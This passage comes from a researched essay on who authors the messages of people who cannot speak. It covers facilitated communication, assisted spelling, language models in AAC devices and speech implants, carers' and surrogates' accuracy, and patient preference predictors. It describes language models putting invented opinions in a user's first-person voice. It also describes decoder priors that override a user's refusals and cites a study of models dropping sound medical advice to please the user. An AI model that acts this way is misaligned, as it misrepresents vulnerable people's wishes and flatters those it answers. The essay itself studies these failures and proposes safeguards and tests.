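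The evidence about these newer methods is less direct because Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller have both declined to have them tested in the way that discredited facilitated communication. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the US professional body for speech-language pathologists and audiologists, rejects the newer methods as well as facilitated communication. According to ASHA's *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026), research has not shown that the messages reliably come from the disabled person.

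ASHA supports letterboards and typing, especially when the person gets explicit reading and writing instruction, a qualified professional assesses their needs, and someone can clearly verify authorship. The same caution about authorship applies to methods that nobody disputes. A nurse who points to the rows of a picture board and reads a patient's blinks might see the answer she expects. The patient could show that the message is their own by using the board to tell her something she doesn't know.

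### The case for assisted spelling, and against testing it

The defenders' best evidence is that a few people who began with a helper now type alone. Vikram Jaswal, a University of Virginia psychologist who works with spellers, told KFF Health News that he has seen people with severe autism type independently, but only a handful of the couple of hundred spellers he has met. He said more research was needed on who could benefit.

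A few people who started with assisted spelling went on to type independently. The messages they type alone are their own, and these messages show that doctors and teachers can badly underestimate a person who doesn't speak. But they don't show who wrote other spellers' messages, or even who wrote these people's own messages while someone else was still holding the board. We also can't tell from so few cases whether assisted spelling taught them to type or they would have learned anyway.

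Some clinicians who were once skeptical have also come to accept assisted communication as authentic. One is Prizant, a speech-language pathologist who first encountered facilitated communication in 1991 and describes his change of mind in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2026). But even an experienced observer sees the same fluent typing that convinces the facilitator, and watching more sessions doesn't help much to establish who is writing the message if the facilitator knows the answer in all of them.

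Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old speller whose mother holds her keyboard, objects to the tests and says that calls for them show a lack of respect for disabled people. Nobody asks speaking people to prove that their words are their own, and a stranger with a stack of pictures could make anyone nervous. When KFF Health News asked why she couldn't type without her mother holding the keyboard, she typed that she could, in settings that "don't include interviews with strangers."

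These are good reasons to change how people run the tests. At home, a friend could show the speller a photo while the speller's mother is in another room, and the mother could then come back and ask what it was. They could do this on ten ordinary evenings, with no researcher present. They could leave out evenings when the speller was tired, as long as they decided to skip the evening before she typed anything.

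These objections don't justify avoiding testing altogether, because the disabled person loses most if the messages aren't theirs. Amy Lutz, a historian whose adult son has profound autism, told KFF Health News that assisted spelling turns someone like him "into a puppet". People who get assisted spelling may also miss out on teaching and communication aids that would work for them. Presuming competence doesn't remove the need for testing either, because it can't show who wrote a reply.

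### The 2026 dispute over public money

In 2026 this became an argument about US government policy. The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee helps guide about $2 billion a year in federal spending on autism research (Respaut, 2026, *Kennedy’s US advisory board puts focus on ‘profound autism’, improved medical care*). In January the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed a new chair and all 20 public members, including Bonker and another speller. Bonker wants the government to pay for training in assisted spelling.

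The committee's draft strategic plan, dated 17 July, describes "text-based and letter-based" approaches that typically involve a trained partner, but doesn't name any of the disputed methods. The committee proposes that public programmes support continued access to a method when "individualized, experience-based evidence" suggests that it works for someone. Under the proposal, Medicaid, the public insurance programme that pays for much disability care, could not exclude a method from home and community services without considering the individual case. The committee also wrote that a lack of controlled studies should not count as proof that a method is ineffective.

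ASHA agrees with that as a general principle, and doesn't want people to wait for research before they get a communication aid. But it replies that controlled studies of methods that depend on a facilitator already exist, including one published in July 2026, and have failed to show that the disabled person is the author. ASHA acknowledges that the draft wouldn't require any agency to endorse a particular method, but expects that states, schools and clinicians would in practice have to drop their policies against the disputed methods.

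ASHA is especially worried about health care, where patients use messages to give consent, refuse treatment or report pain. It fears the draft might require hospitals to accept a facilitator much as they accept a sign language interpreter. A patient who signs can usually repeat the message to a second interpreter, who can check the translation. The hospital can't do this check if a patient can type only with one particular helper.

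In a similar fight in New York, state senator Patricia Fahy added wording to a disability bill so that payments would go to "verified" communication methods, and advocates for spellers responded with intense scorn. The federal committee had voted to approve its plan by 2 September, according to the Autism Society (2026).

The two sides may be closer on funding than they sound. Deciding funding person by person would be reasonable if the evidence included a message-passing test. Someone who passed could keep their method, whatever the studies found about other people. Experience alone is much weaker evidence, because families whose facilitators wrote every word also had years of encouraging experience.

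### Could a language model become the facilitator?

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models in speech-generating devices would repeat the mistake made with facilitated communication. They use casuistry, an ethical method that compares a new case with a similar one that people have already judged. In their comparison, the facilitator corresponds to the model, or sometimes to the model and the person who writes its instructions.

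They imagine a device that listens to the conversation and answers by itself. To simulate it, they typed one side of a chat and let ChatGPT supply the other. When the first speaker mentioned rain, ChatGPT replied that rain can be cosy but also gloomy, and when they mentioned a pub crawl with a quiz, it replied that this sounded like great fun. A friend might have enjoyed this chat and believed that the user wanted to come on the pub crawl on Friday, although the user had contributed nothing.

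Personalising the model doesn't necessarily help. In a second simulation, the researchers told ChatGPT to speak for a woman who lived in Mansfield, a town in England, and liked Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City football club. It soon wrote that Mansfield was "a pretty cool place to live", though her profile included no opinion of the town. If whoever writes the profile, such as a carer, is also wrong about the person, the device could combine those mistakes with opinions the model made up.

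The comparison with facilitated communication does not hold when the user understands the message and chooses it. A literate woman who reads "Mansfield is a pretty cool place to live", snorts and deletes it is in a very different position from someone whose hand a facilitator is moving. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this distinction and don't claim that every device with a language model is a form of facilitated communication. They also cite a consultation in which the AAC community seemed to welcome better word and sentence prediction.

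This gives less protection when rejecting a suggestion takes more time or effort. The man who spelled out his soup order with a brain implant would need another half hour to replace a suggested sentence of that length, so he might reasonably accept one that was nearly right. If he does this often, people will see many messages that he approved, but few will say quite what he meant.

Whose message it is also depends on the alternatives the user can choose from. *SPICA* (Murali, 2026) describes a system that shows an AAC user three complete replies to choose from. The system draws on a profile and on personal records, which can include journals that caregivers wrote. The researchers tested it on 205 invented profiles and with one real AAC user, who held two conversations of 20 turns each.

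Picking one of three suggested replies conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, and the model supplies the rest of the sentence. The choice may not even reflect what the partner wants to know. If a friend asks about Friday and the screen offers "I'd love to", "Sounds great" and "Count me in", the user can choose a tone, but all three replies accept the invitation. The screen, like a communication board, would need a refusal and a way to reject every option before anyone could treat the answer as the user's decision.

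Children who are still learning language need even more care. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist who asked a child three separate questions about a photograph. The child used a speech device to answer "nervous", "me" and "Mom". A language model could easily turn those words into "I was nervous because I missed my mom", which sounds better but adds a reason the child never gave and may not have worked out yet. Griffiths and colleagues point out that young AAC users need time to find out what they think as well as to say it, and a device that finishes the thought for them could take that time away.

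### Ten months with a personal model

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who lost his speech as a teenager, tried training a model on his own words. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For seven months he typed all his face-to-face conversation into an app, except for at least one complaint about a neighbour, which he typed in his old notes app. The team removed some of the resulting 19,764 messages and used the rest to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to finish his sentences. He then used the model for three months. Its suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, and he could accept all or part of one with a tap or keep typing.

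He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%. When he did, he took an average of 7.5 words, and in 114 of the 153 cases he took every word offered. He averaged 42 words a minute in those messages, against 31 without suggestions, but the speeds varied widely and he chose when to accept, so the model may not have caused the difference. He rated his control over his own voice at 3.9 out of 5.

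The averages don't show how much the results varied between situations. The model was good at explaining his research, and he accepted 74 words from it during one visit to a technology company. When he helped a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. The model also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic or chatting about the weekend.

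One of the helpful suggestions is a harder case. He was describing a study, and the model added that its author "later analyzed the themes in the responses." He hadn't planned to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate. For the purposes of conversation, the sentence is his, because he read it, agreed with it and could have refused it. But it is much weaker evidence of what he would have said unprompted. If a system logged it as his own wording and trained on it, the system would later suggest the model's idea back to him as part of his style. Software that learns preferences from messages should therefore record which words the user typed and which they only accepted.

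Weinberg's model had also learned from messages that were tamer than his usual ones. He swore less and made fewer dark jokes once he knew the app was storing his words. He then used an automatic filter to remove 269 offensive messages, partly because he didn't trust the model to swear at the right moments. This was a sensible choice, and he made it himself. If a carer or a company made it for someone else, that person's device might never suggest anything rude, and they might not know why.

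### When people doubt a real message

People often read Weinberg's screen while he typed, so they sometimes took a grey suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The model had contributed to about one message in 43, but the friend could not tell which ones.

Other AAC users have the same worry. Weinberg and colleagues cite research in which AAC users feared people would think them lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-generated replies. Moulam, who uses AAC herself, warns in *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* (2026) that predicted replies could give vulnerable users answers they wouldn't have chosen. She adds that a user might switch an AI feature on or off by accident, or misunderstand what it does.

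In an earlier study that Weinberg and colleagues describe, some AAC users were willing to give up some authorship to get a comment in quickly. Speed matters for a joke, for example, because it usually isn't funny if it arrives two minutes late. A user who accepts help with a joke might still insist on writing every word of a message to their doctor, so it makes sense to let users turn suggestions off for some conversations.

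A log of every keystroke would help users prove that a message was theirs. But Weinberg's experience suggests that people speak less freely when a device records everything. A compromise would keep the log on the user's own device, under their control, and mark accepted suggestions without storing the rest of the conversation.

### How a prior can override a signal

Weinberg could see each suggestion and ignore it, but a decoder that combines a weak signal with a language model's predictions may select an answer before the user sees anything.

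Suppose a nurse asks a man with a brain implant if he wants visitors. His brain signals favour "no" by 60 to 40. The language model gives "yes" a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, because people usually welcome visitors. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives odds for "yes" of 19 × 40/60, or about 12.7 to 1. The device outputs "yes" and reports 93% confidence.

| How strongly the signal favours "no" | Probability of "yes" with no prior expectation | Probability of "yes" when the model expects it at 95% |
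|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 93% |
| 80% | 20% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 68% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

To get a "no" past this model with signals at 60 to 40, he would have to produce eight independent ones in a row.

The calculation is correct if the 95% is right for him, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose he wants visitors on 95 days out of 100, and his signals are right 90% of the time. A decoder that used only the signals would be right on about 90 days and would relay four or five of his five refusals. With the language model added, the device would say "yes" every day, so it would be right on 95 days but would never relay a refusal. Anyone who compared the two scores would choose the second device, even though it would give the same answers without any signals from the implant.

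Accuracy alone can't establish that a message is the user's. Developers should also report how often the device gets unexpected answers right, because only the user can supply those.

### Speech implants

Most of the best speech implants use a language model. The implant records activity in brain areas that control speech, and a decoder estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make. The language model then helps find a likely sentence that fits those sounds. Adding a language model can make decoding much more accurate. *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) at the company Tether Evo, includes a system that decoded a person's attempted handwriting. The decoder got 94.1% of the characters right by itself, and more than 99% with a language model.

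With signals that good, the model mostly fixes spelling, but Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that when the signals are weak, it can produce fluent text that goes beyond what the brain activity supports. Suppose a woman tries to say "I can't eat". If the device prints "I cam't eat", people will still understand her, but if it prints "I can eat", they won't notice the mistake and may bring her food. The usual measure, the share of wrong words, counts each as one error. The review recommends separately reporting errors that change the meaning, and also reporting how much of the output comes from the language model.

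Casey Harrell's home implant works very well, but 8% of his sentences, roughly 14,600, weren't even mostly correct. Harrell has full command of language and can tell people when the device makes a mistake. Someone with aphasia might not notice the mistake, or might be unable to explain it.

Khajehnejad and colleagues propose keeping three parts of the system separate: the evidence from the brain, the language model's predictions, and the rule for when to speak, revise or wait. In the example of the visitors, the screen could then show that the brain signals slightly favour "no" and that the "yes" comes from the language model. When the two conflict, the device should ask again or indicate that the answer is uncertain.

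Several of the other safeguards Khajehnejad and colleagues propose give the user more control. The user should be able to start and stop decoding reliably, so that the device doesn't speak thoughts they meant to keep private. The device should ask for confirmation when it is unsure or the message has serious consequences, and let the user quickly take a sentence back. Users should also be able to limit how much the model completes. If the model paraphrases or predicts what comes next, Khajehnejad and colleagues call it a co-author, and they think developers should describe the result as joint expression, not transcription.

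Confirmation is less reliable if the man's "yes, that's right" goes through the same decoder and language model as his original message, because the model will probably favor a confirmation. This matters for many of the people most likely to need confirmation. The man needs a separate signal for rejecting a message, such as a blink, that the model can't change.

### A message-passing test for software

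The test that exposed facilitators can be adapted for any device that helps to write messages. The user sees something that the software has no information about, then has to convey it through the device.

1. Turn off the device's camera and microphone, and remove its access to messages and calendars.
2. Draw one of four pictures at random and show it to the user where neither the device nor any helper can see it.
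3. Ask the user to describe the picture with the device.
4. Give the message to a judge who hasn't seen the picture, and ask which of the four it describes.
5. Repeat this ten times, with new pictures.
6. Run the device again with the user's signals replaced by noise or by a recording from another day.

A device that ignored the user would produce a match a quarter of the time, however fluent its messages were. It would get six or more out of ten only about 2% of the time, so a score of six is fairly good evidence that the messages carry some information from the user. The sixth step checks for leaks by running the device on noise. If the matches continue, the software or the judge is getting the answer from somewhere else.

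Some of the pictures should be surprising. If the model has learned that a man loves football, a picture of a football tests very little, because the device might write about football anyway. A picture of a goat on a roof would be a better test. Running the test with the language model switched off would also help show whether the model helps him say unexpected things or replaces them with likely ones.

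A picture test shows that the device can pass on facts, but not that it can pass on preferences, where the model might favour expected answers much more strongly. If the person can also choose by reaching, a carer could offer two unfamiliar snacks while the device is out of the room and note which one the person takes. The person could later use the device to say which they preferred. If the message usually matches the choice, the device is probably reporting the person's own taste rather than the average person's.

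A good score shows that the user can convey their own content with the device, but the device might still add an opinion to the next message, so the log of accepted suggestions remains useful. A user who scores poorly may still have something to say. They may have been tired or may not have understood the task, and a simpler device might work.

People are also less likely to find this test insulting, because it can be presented as a test of the product. Developers could do much of the testing before a user sees the device, for example by checking how often it overrides a clear but unlikely signal. They can repeat the sixth step thousands of times without tiring anyone.

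Whoever tests such a system should test it again whenever the software changes. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Weinberg describes spending months refining an AI-generated voice that sounded Argentine, as he does. Then the company that supplied it updated its model, and the voice began to change accent mid-sentence. He could hear that something was wrong, but an update that changed the probability a model assigns to "yes" would give no audible sign.

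Somebody like Suzan, who can't follow a request to describe a picture, can't take the test in this form. Software may still make useful guesses about how she feels, but it shouldn't express them in the first person. "I'm uncomfortable, please move me" sounds like a request from Suzan, and nobody would know that she hadn't made it. If the message instead says that she may be uncomfortable and that this is the software's guess, a carer knows to check.

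## Can carers, or a model of the person, answer for them?

Parents and care staff answer questions every day for people who can't answer themselves, and software could learn to do the same. It is hard to know how often such answers are right, because the person can't correct them. For toys, snacks and activities, researchers can compare a carer's guesses with what the person chooses. For medical treatment, researchers ask people who can speak which treatments they would want, then ask a relative of each person to guess the answers.

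### How well carers know someone's likes

In 1988 and again in 1991, Green, Reid and colleagues compared staff opinion with systematic preference tests of people with profound disabilities. *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification* (Fisher, Piazza and colleagues, 1996) summarises both studies. Tests with a set of 12 items were generally better than carers at finding things people liked. When carers rated an item highly but the person didn't often choose it, the item failed as a reinforcer, so the carers were probably wrong. The Winnipeg teacher whose rankings barely matched her pupils' test results may have been fairly typical.

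The tests had a weakness too, because everyone got the same 12 items, many of them unfamiliar. For half the people in the 1991 study, the set contained at most one strong favourite. Green and colleagues concluded that carers' opinions could sometimes improve the set.

Carers' opinions also go into written plans. In person-centred planning, staff and family meet to plan someone's support around what that person wants. For *A systematic evaluation of preferences identified through person-centered planning* (1999), Reid and colleagues held such meetings for four people with profound multiple disabilities. They then presented a sample of the listed items and activities and recorded whether each person approached or avoided them. Of those the plans called preferred, 33% were strong preferences, 42% were moderate ones, and the remaining quarter were neither. For two of the four people, the plans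 listed as preferred several things they didn't like, including some they frequently avoided.

Four people are too few to give a reliable error rate. But if five of a plan's 20 entries are wrong, new staff can't tell which five, and they may keep offering an activity the person dislikes for years because the plan lists it as a favourite.

Carers did better with the four care-home residents whom Bigwood and colleagues tested. The carers had named six of the seven things the residents said they liked. But all four residents could talk, so the carers may just have remembered what they had heard. Luka's carers also named cards, which he didn't mention and which didn't rank near the top in his tests.

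### Carers propose, the person chooses

Fisher and colleagues tried using carers to decide what to test. They worked with six young people, aged 5 to 17, in a hospital unit for severe destructive behaviour. All had severe or profound intellectual disabilities, and the carers were mostly their mothers.

Each carer first ranked a standard list of 16 items, including a mirror, coffee grounds and an ice pack, by how much the young person would like them. An interviewer then spent 15 to 20 minutes asking the carer about sights, sounds, smells, foods, toys, kinds of touch and kinds of company the young person might like, and the exact conditions for each. Peanut butter, for example, might have to be smooth and on lightly toasted bread. The carer also ranked the list of items that came from the interview. The young people chose between every pair of items on each list, which meant 120 choices and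 about an hour per list.

The carers' rankings of the standard items had a correlation of 0.19 with the young people's choices, which could easily have been chance. For the items the carers had suggested themselves, the correlation was 0.32. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.32 means that a carer shown two items from the list will pick the one the young person prefers 61% of the time, compared with 56% at 0.19 and 50% for guessing. The carers' own items should also have been harder to rank, because they were all things the carers already believed were favourites.

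Five of the young people then took part in a reinforcer assessment. They could stand in one of two squares, or sit in one of two chairs, to get the top-ranked item from either the standard list or the carer's list. All five came to favour the item from the carer's list, though some people's choices varied from session to session.

So carers who ranked items badly were still good at suggesting them. Their suggestions matter because a test can't identify a favourite that nobody included, as happened with Nina and conversation. The study doesn't show that the carers' own first choices would have worked as well, because every item in the final comparison had already won a choice test.

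Others have since adapted the interview. A revised form from Washington DSHS, the state's social services department, includes a question about which kinds of attention the person most enjoys, such as a hug or a pat on the back. A conversational AI system could easily ask these questions and follow up for details, but it should save the answers as things to try and leave the ranking to the person. A standard list is still useful because some carers can name only a few items, and someone new to the job may not know any.

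### How well relatives predict medical decisions

When a patient can't make a medical decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often the next of kin. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each patient said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as their heart stopping after months in a coma, and the surrogate separately predicted their answers.

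The surrogates gave the right answer about 68% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely, an answer that reliable carries only about 0.1 bits of information, out of a possible 1. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates answer more accurately when families have discussed the patient's preferences beforehand. Shalowitz and colleagues report that surrogates were no more accurate after explicit discussions, or when the patient had chosen them personally. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites similar findings and adds that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know after a discussion, which could just mean they guess with more confidence. But the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the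 patient were considerably more accurate. In another study, of 60 pairs, it helped surrogates to listen while the patient talked about their values with a member of the research team. Perhaps a conversation with a trained outsider covers things that families leave out.

A high percentage can also hide how little surrogates know. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. When the question was whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted a yes for 195 patients too. If they had handed out those predictions at random, they would still have agreed with the patients about 95% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

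kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Five patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates correctly predicted one of those refusals. In another scenario, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot, and surrogates correctly predicted this for two of them. These surrogates mostly knew what people in general want, much like the speech decoder that is right on 95 days out of 100 but never relays a refusal.

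Surrogates also mix in their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside, and suggests that differences in attitude to risk may explain some of their errors. A daughter who would accept any treatment with a slim chance of success may assume that her father would too, and a sister who shares her optimism would probably make the same mistake.

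### Predicting a wish from similar people

If relatives mostly reproduce the majority view, a computer could do that directly. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed this in 2007, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler worked it out more fully in 2014 as the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about imaginary medical situations and record details such as their age, religion and education. When a patient could no longer decide, a doctor would enter the patient's own details. The software might then report that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had severe Alzheimer's disease.

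The 2007 version was much cruder and used no personal details. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where Shalowitz and colleagues could compare this rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier.

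Surrogates who had known the person for years were no more accurate than one rule applied to everybody, but the two probably made different mistakes. If 78% of people would refuse a treatment, a rule that predicts refusal is wrong about the other 22%, while a wife who knows that her husband is unusual might predict his choice correctly.

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they call the first working example of a patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. Using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, they predicted whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic details, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.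 How good 70.6% is depends on how evenly the answers were split. The test also covered only one question, which is one that surveys ask.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted such a predictor in routine care by 2025. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea. But they wanted to keep control of the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny patients expensive care.

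People with profound disabilities have a particular reason to fear this. Suppose a doctor applied the 2007 rule to Suzan, who may never reason or communicate in the way the survey respondents had in mind. It would predict that she doesn't want her life saved. But the respondents were imagining losing abilities they had always had, and Suzan has no earlier life with those abilities to compare hers with. This would be a misuse of the rule, which Shalowitz and colleagues designed for patients who were once able to decide, but software that takes only an age and a diagnosis as input wouldn't prevent it.

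### A model trained on one person

Critics of the predictor object that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what other people of the same age and religion want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a version that learns from the individual. They would fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. This could include the patient's emails, blog posts, records of past treatment decisions, and answers to questions about treatment given while the patient could still decide. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want.

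Such a model might draw on an old email in which a man told a friend whose father couldn't speak after a stroke that he would never want to live like that himself. A relative may never have seen that email. The model could cite it as a reason for its answer, and the family could decide whether he meant what he wrote or was just upset that day.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers the many objections published so far. One is that social media posts often show the life someone wants others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that people also say what sounds good when they plan their care with a doctor, and that other data could replace the posts. Some patients might not want a machine to go through their letters, so the paper proposes asking permission in advance where possible. Critics also point out that the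 model couldn't understand the reasons behind a wish, but a brother's correct report that a patient didn't want dialysis is useful even if he doesn't know why.

The more serious problem is that a language model's answers sound equally confident whether they are based on the patient's emails or on no information about the patient. Earp and colleagues want the model to report how uncertain its answers are. Relatives could then see which answers were mostly guesses.

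It is still largely unknown how accurate the predictions are. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own design. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early system that learned their priorities from structured scenarios. It doesn't give the number of participants or say whether they chose before seeing the system's suggestion. People often go along with a reasonable suggestion, so agreement could be much higher if they saw it first.

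*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing the models 20 of the person's other choices made little or no difference to their accuracy. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. So 20 choices contained enough information to predict most of a person's other choices, but the language models did not use it. The models only saw the examples in their prompts, however, and fine-tuning might work better.

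Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who has lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues suggest testing the predictive models on people who can still answer, including some who will soon lose that ability. This would suit a person with early dementia, who could record their answers now and correct the model while they still understand it. A man with ALS who can still spell out answers doesn't need a model to predict today's decisions, since the doctor can ask him.

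### When the person has never written anything

Weinberg had thousands of his own messages to train a model on, but Suzan has no messages, emails, search history or past treatment decisions, and she can't answer questionnaires. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on artificial patients generated from real survey responses. It had 48 treatment choices from each patient, all involving trade-offs between things such as survival, health problems and cost.

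A language model trained on the many medical notes, school reports and other documents about Suzan would learn how professionals describe her. Where those documents lacked information, it might fall back on whatever was most common in its original training data, a risk that Starke and a colleague raised about personalised models in general. The result could be a fluent first-person account, in Suzan's name, of what an average person would want. Models can also learn from video and sound, as Earp and colleagues point out, but somebody still has to label the recordings with what her movements mean.

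Earp and colleagues also list answers from relatives and others close to the patient as a possible source of data. For Suzan, this would probably be the main source. The model would then be another way of consulting her parents, so it shouldn't count as a second opinion.

Suppose a mother is right about her son's preferences 70% of the time. She says he would rather stay at home than go on a trip, and before she spoke both seemed equally likely. If a second person who is also right 70% of the time independently reaches the same view, the probability that she is right rises from 70% to about 84%. Suppose instead that a model has learned everything it knows about her son from her, and agrees with her 95% of the time. It agrees just as often when she is wrong as when she is right, so its agreement leaves the probability at 70%.

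If the model's prediction differs from the person's answer, she may have answered a similar question differently last month, and it is worth asking her what has changed.

A model may also defer to whoever is typing. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how language models responded when users said they preferred a worse option, either for themselves or for a parent in their care. It measured how much more often models abandoned appropriate initial advice when users stated this preference than when they stated none. The increase was 1.3 percentage points smaller when a carer was asking, but the uncertainty ranged from 7.1 points smaller to 4.7 points larger, so there was no clear sign that models were harder to sway when the user was speaking for someone else. A parent who asks such a model about their son could easily get their own opinion back.

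Nobody knows how often relatives are right about medical decisions for people like Suzan. The 68% figure comes from patients who could give their own answers, which she has never been able to do. Her parents could still test how well they know her everyday tastes by each writing down, before a preference assessment, what they expect her to choose. If both do badly, they have reason to be less confident about the bigger decisions too, though a parent who doesn't know her favourite toy may still know well how she copes with hospitals.

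### What others are supposed to decide

Someone has to make these decisions anyway, and the law offers several standards for making them. Under substituted judgement, which most US states use for patients who have lost the ability to decide, a surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the decision-maker chooses what would be best for the person overall.

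The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. If nobody can establish what an adult wants even after significant efforts, the UN committee that monitors the convention calls for a decision based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests.

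If a woman with advanced dementia was a vegetarian for fifty years but now keeps taking sausages from her neighbour's plate, the standards can lead to different decisions about whether to serve her meat. They also differ in how useful they are for someone like Suzan.

| Standard | The woman and the sausages | Someone who has never been able to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgement | Vegetarian food, if that is what she would choose with her old abilities | No earlier decisions or values to reconstruct |
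| Best interests | Depends on her pleasure, her health and how much her old principles still matter to her welfare | Others judge her welfare, with her reactions as part of the evidence |
| Best interpretation of will and preferences | Her fifty years as a vegetarian and her reaching for sausages both count, and someone has to weigh them | Her reactions, past and present, as the people who know her understand them |

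Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) argue in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that even a good prediction of what a child will want in future can't justify substituted judgement as it does for adults, though it could help in working out the child's best interests. Best interests is the usual principle for children with severe cognitive disability. The same difficulty arises for an adult who has never had the ability to decide. A model could answer "what would she choose if she could understand this?", but if Suzan could understand surgery, her life would have been so different that it is hard to see whose preference the model would be predicting.

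Deciding in a person's best interests still involves taking account of what they show us. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp point out that a treatment that would help in theory may not be worth giving if staff have to restrain the patient repeatedly. If a man fights every blood test, his doctors have a reason to do fewer, however much or little he understands about them.

### Helping someone decide, or deciding for them

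In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision and others help. Helpers might explain the options in pictures, arrange a visit to a new home, or go through the choice again on a day when the person is less tired. The case for this approach is strongest for people who have some language, like the woman who wasn't allowed in the kitchen. Many of them can make decisions that other people have always made for them, and they get no practice at deciding if they are never allowed to do it.

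*Supported Decision Making in South America* analyses three projects, all of which used elements of person-centred planning. Good support takes time, and in Colombia each participant had five planning sessions of about two and a half hours. The analysis cites reports of paternalistic attitudes and of supporters being pressed to consider what relatives and friends wanted. It describes person-centred planning as a possible safeguard against coercion. Such planning may not be enough on its own, because the plans that Reid and colleagues tested came from meetings that were also supposed to centre on the person, and these still produced lists that included things people avoided.

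The main objection is that supporters can record their own decisions as the person's preferences, especially when the person communicates very little. Suppose the staff of a care home want to move Suzan to a cheaper home. They show her a photo of it, and she looks at it for four seconds. If they record that they chose the move in her best interests, her parents can ask why it is best for her and argue about the cost. But if they record that Suzan expressed a preference for the new home, the decision looks like hers, and her parents would seem to be opposing their own daughter. This can happen even when supporters are honest because, like facilitators, they may see the answer they expect.

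Defenders of the UN standard can reply that best-interests decisions can also hide whether anyone considered the person's preferences. Professionals have long cited best interests when putting people in institutions without asking what they liked. Staff who have to look for a person's will must at least spend time with her, and they may notice that she cries in crowded rooms.

Both sides have a point, and a lot depends on whether the person could have changed the outcome. Before Suzan visits the new home, her supporters could write down which reactions would count against the move, such as eating less or crying more than she usually does in a new place. Someone with no stake in the decision could watch the visit and make a separate record. If the supporters can't name any reaction that would make them reconsider, they are making the decision themselves. They may still be right to make it,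 but they should record it as their own so her parents know whom to challenge.

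## What should a system do while it is unsure, and how should it check itself?

An assistant in a care home may be 70% sure that a resident wants the radio on. It could act on that guess, ask her again or leave the radio off. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be for her.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let B be the benefit of acting if the guess is right, and H the harm of acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of being right is p, acting gains pB − (1 − p)H on average. This is positive when

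p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, it is 95%.

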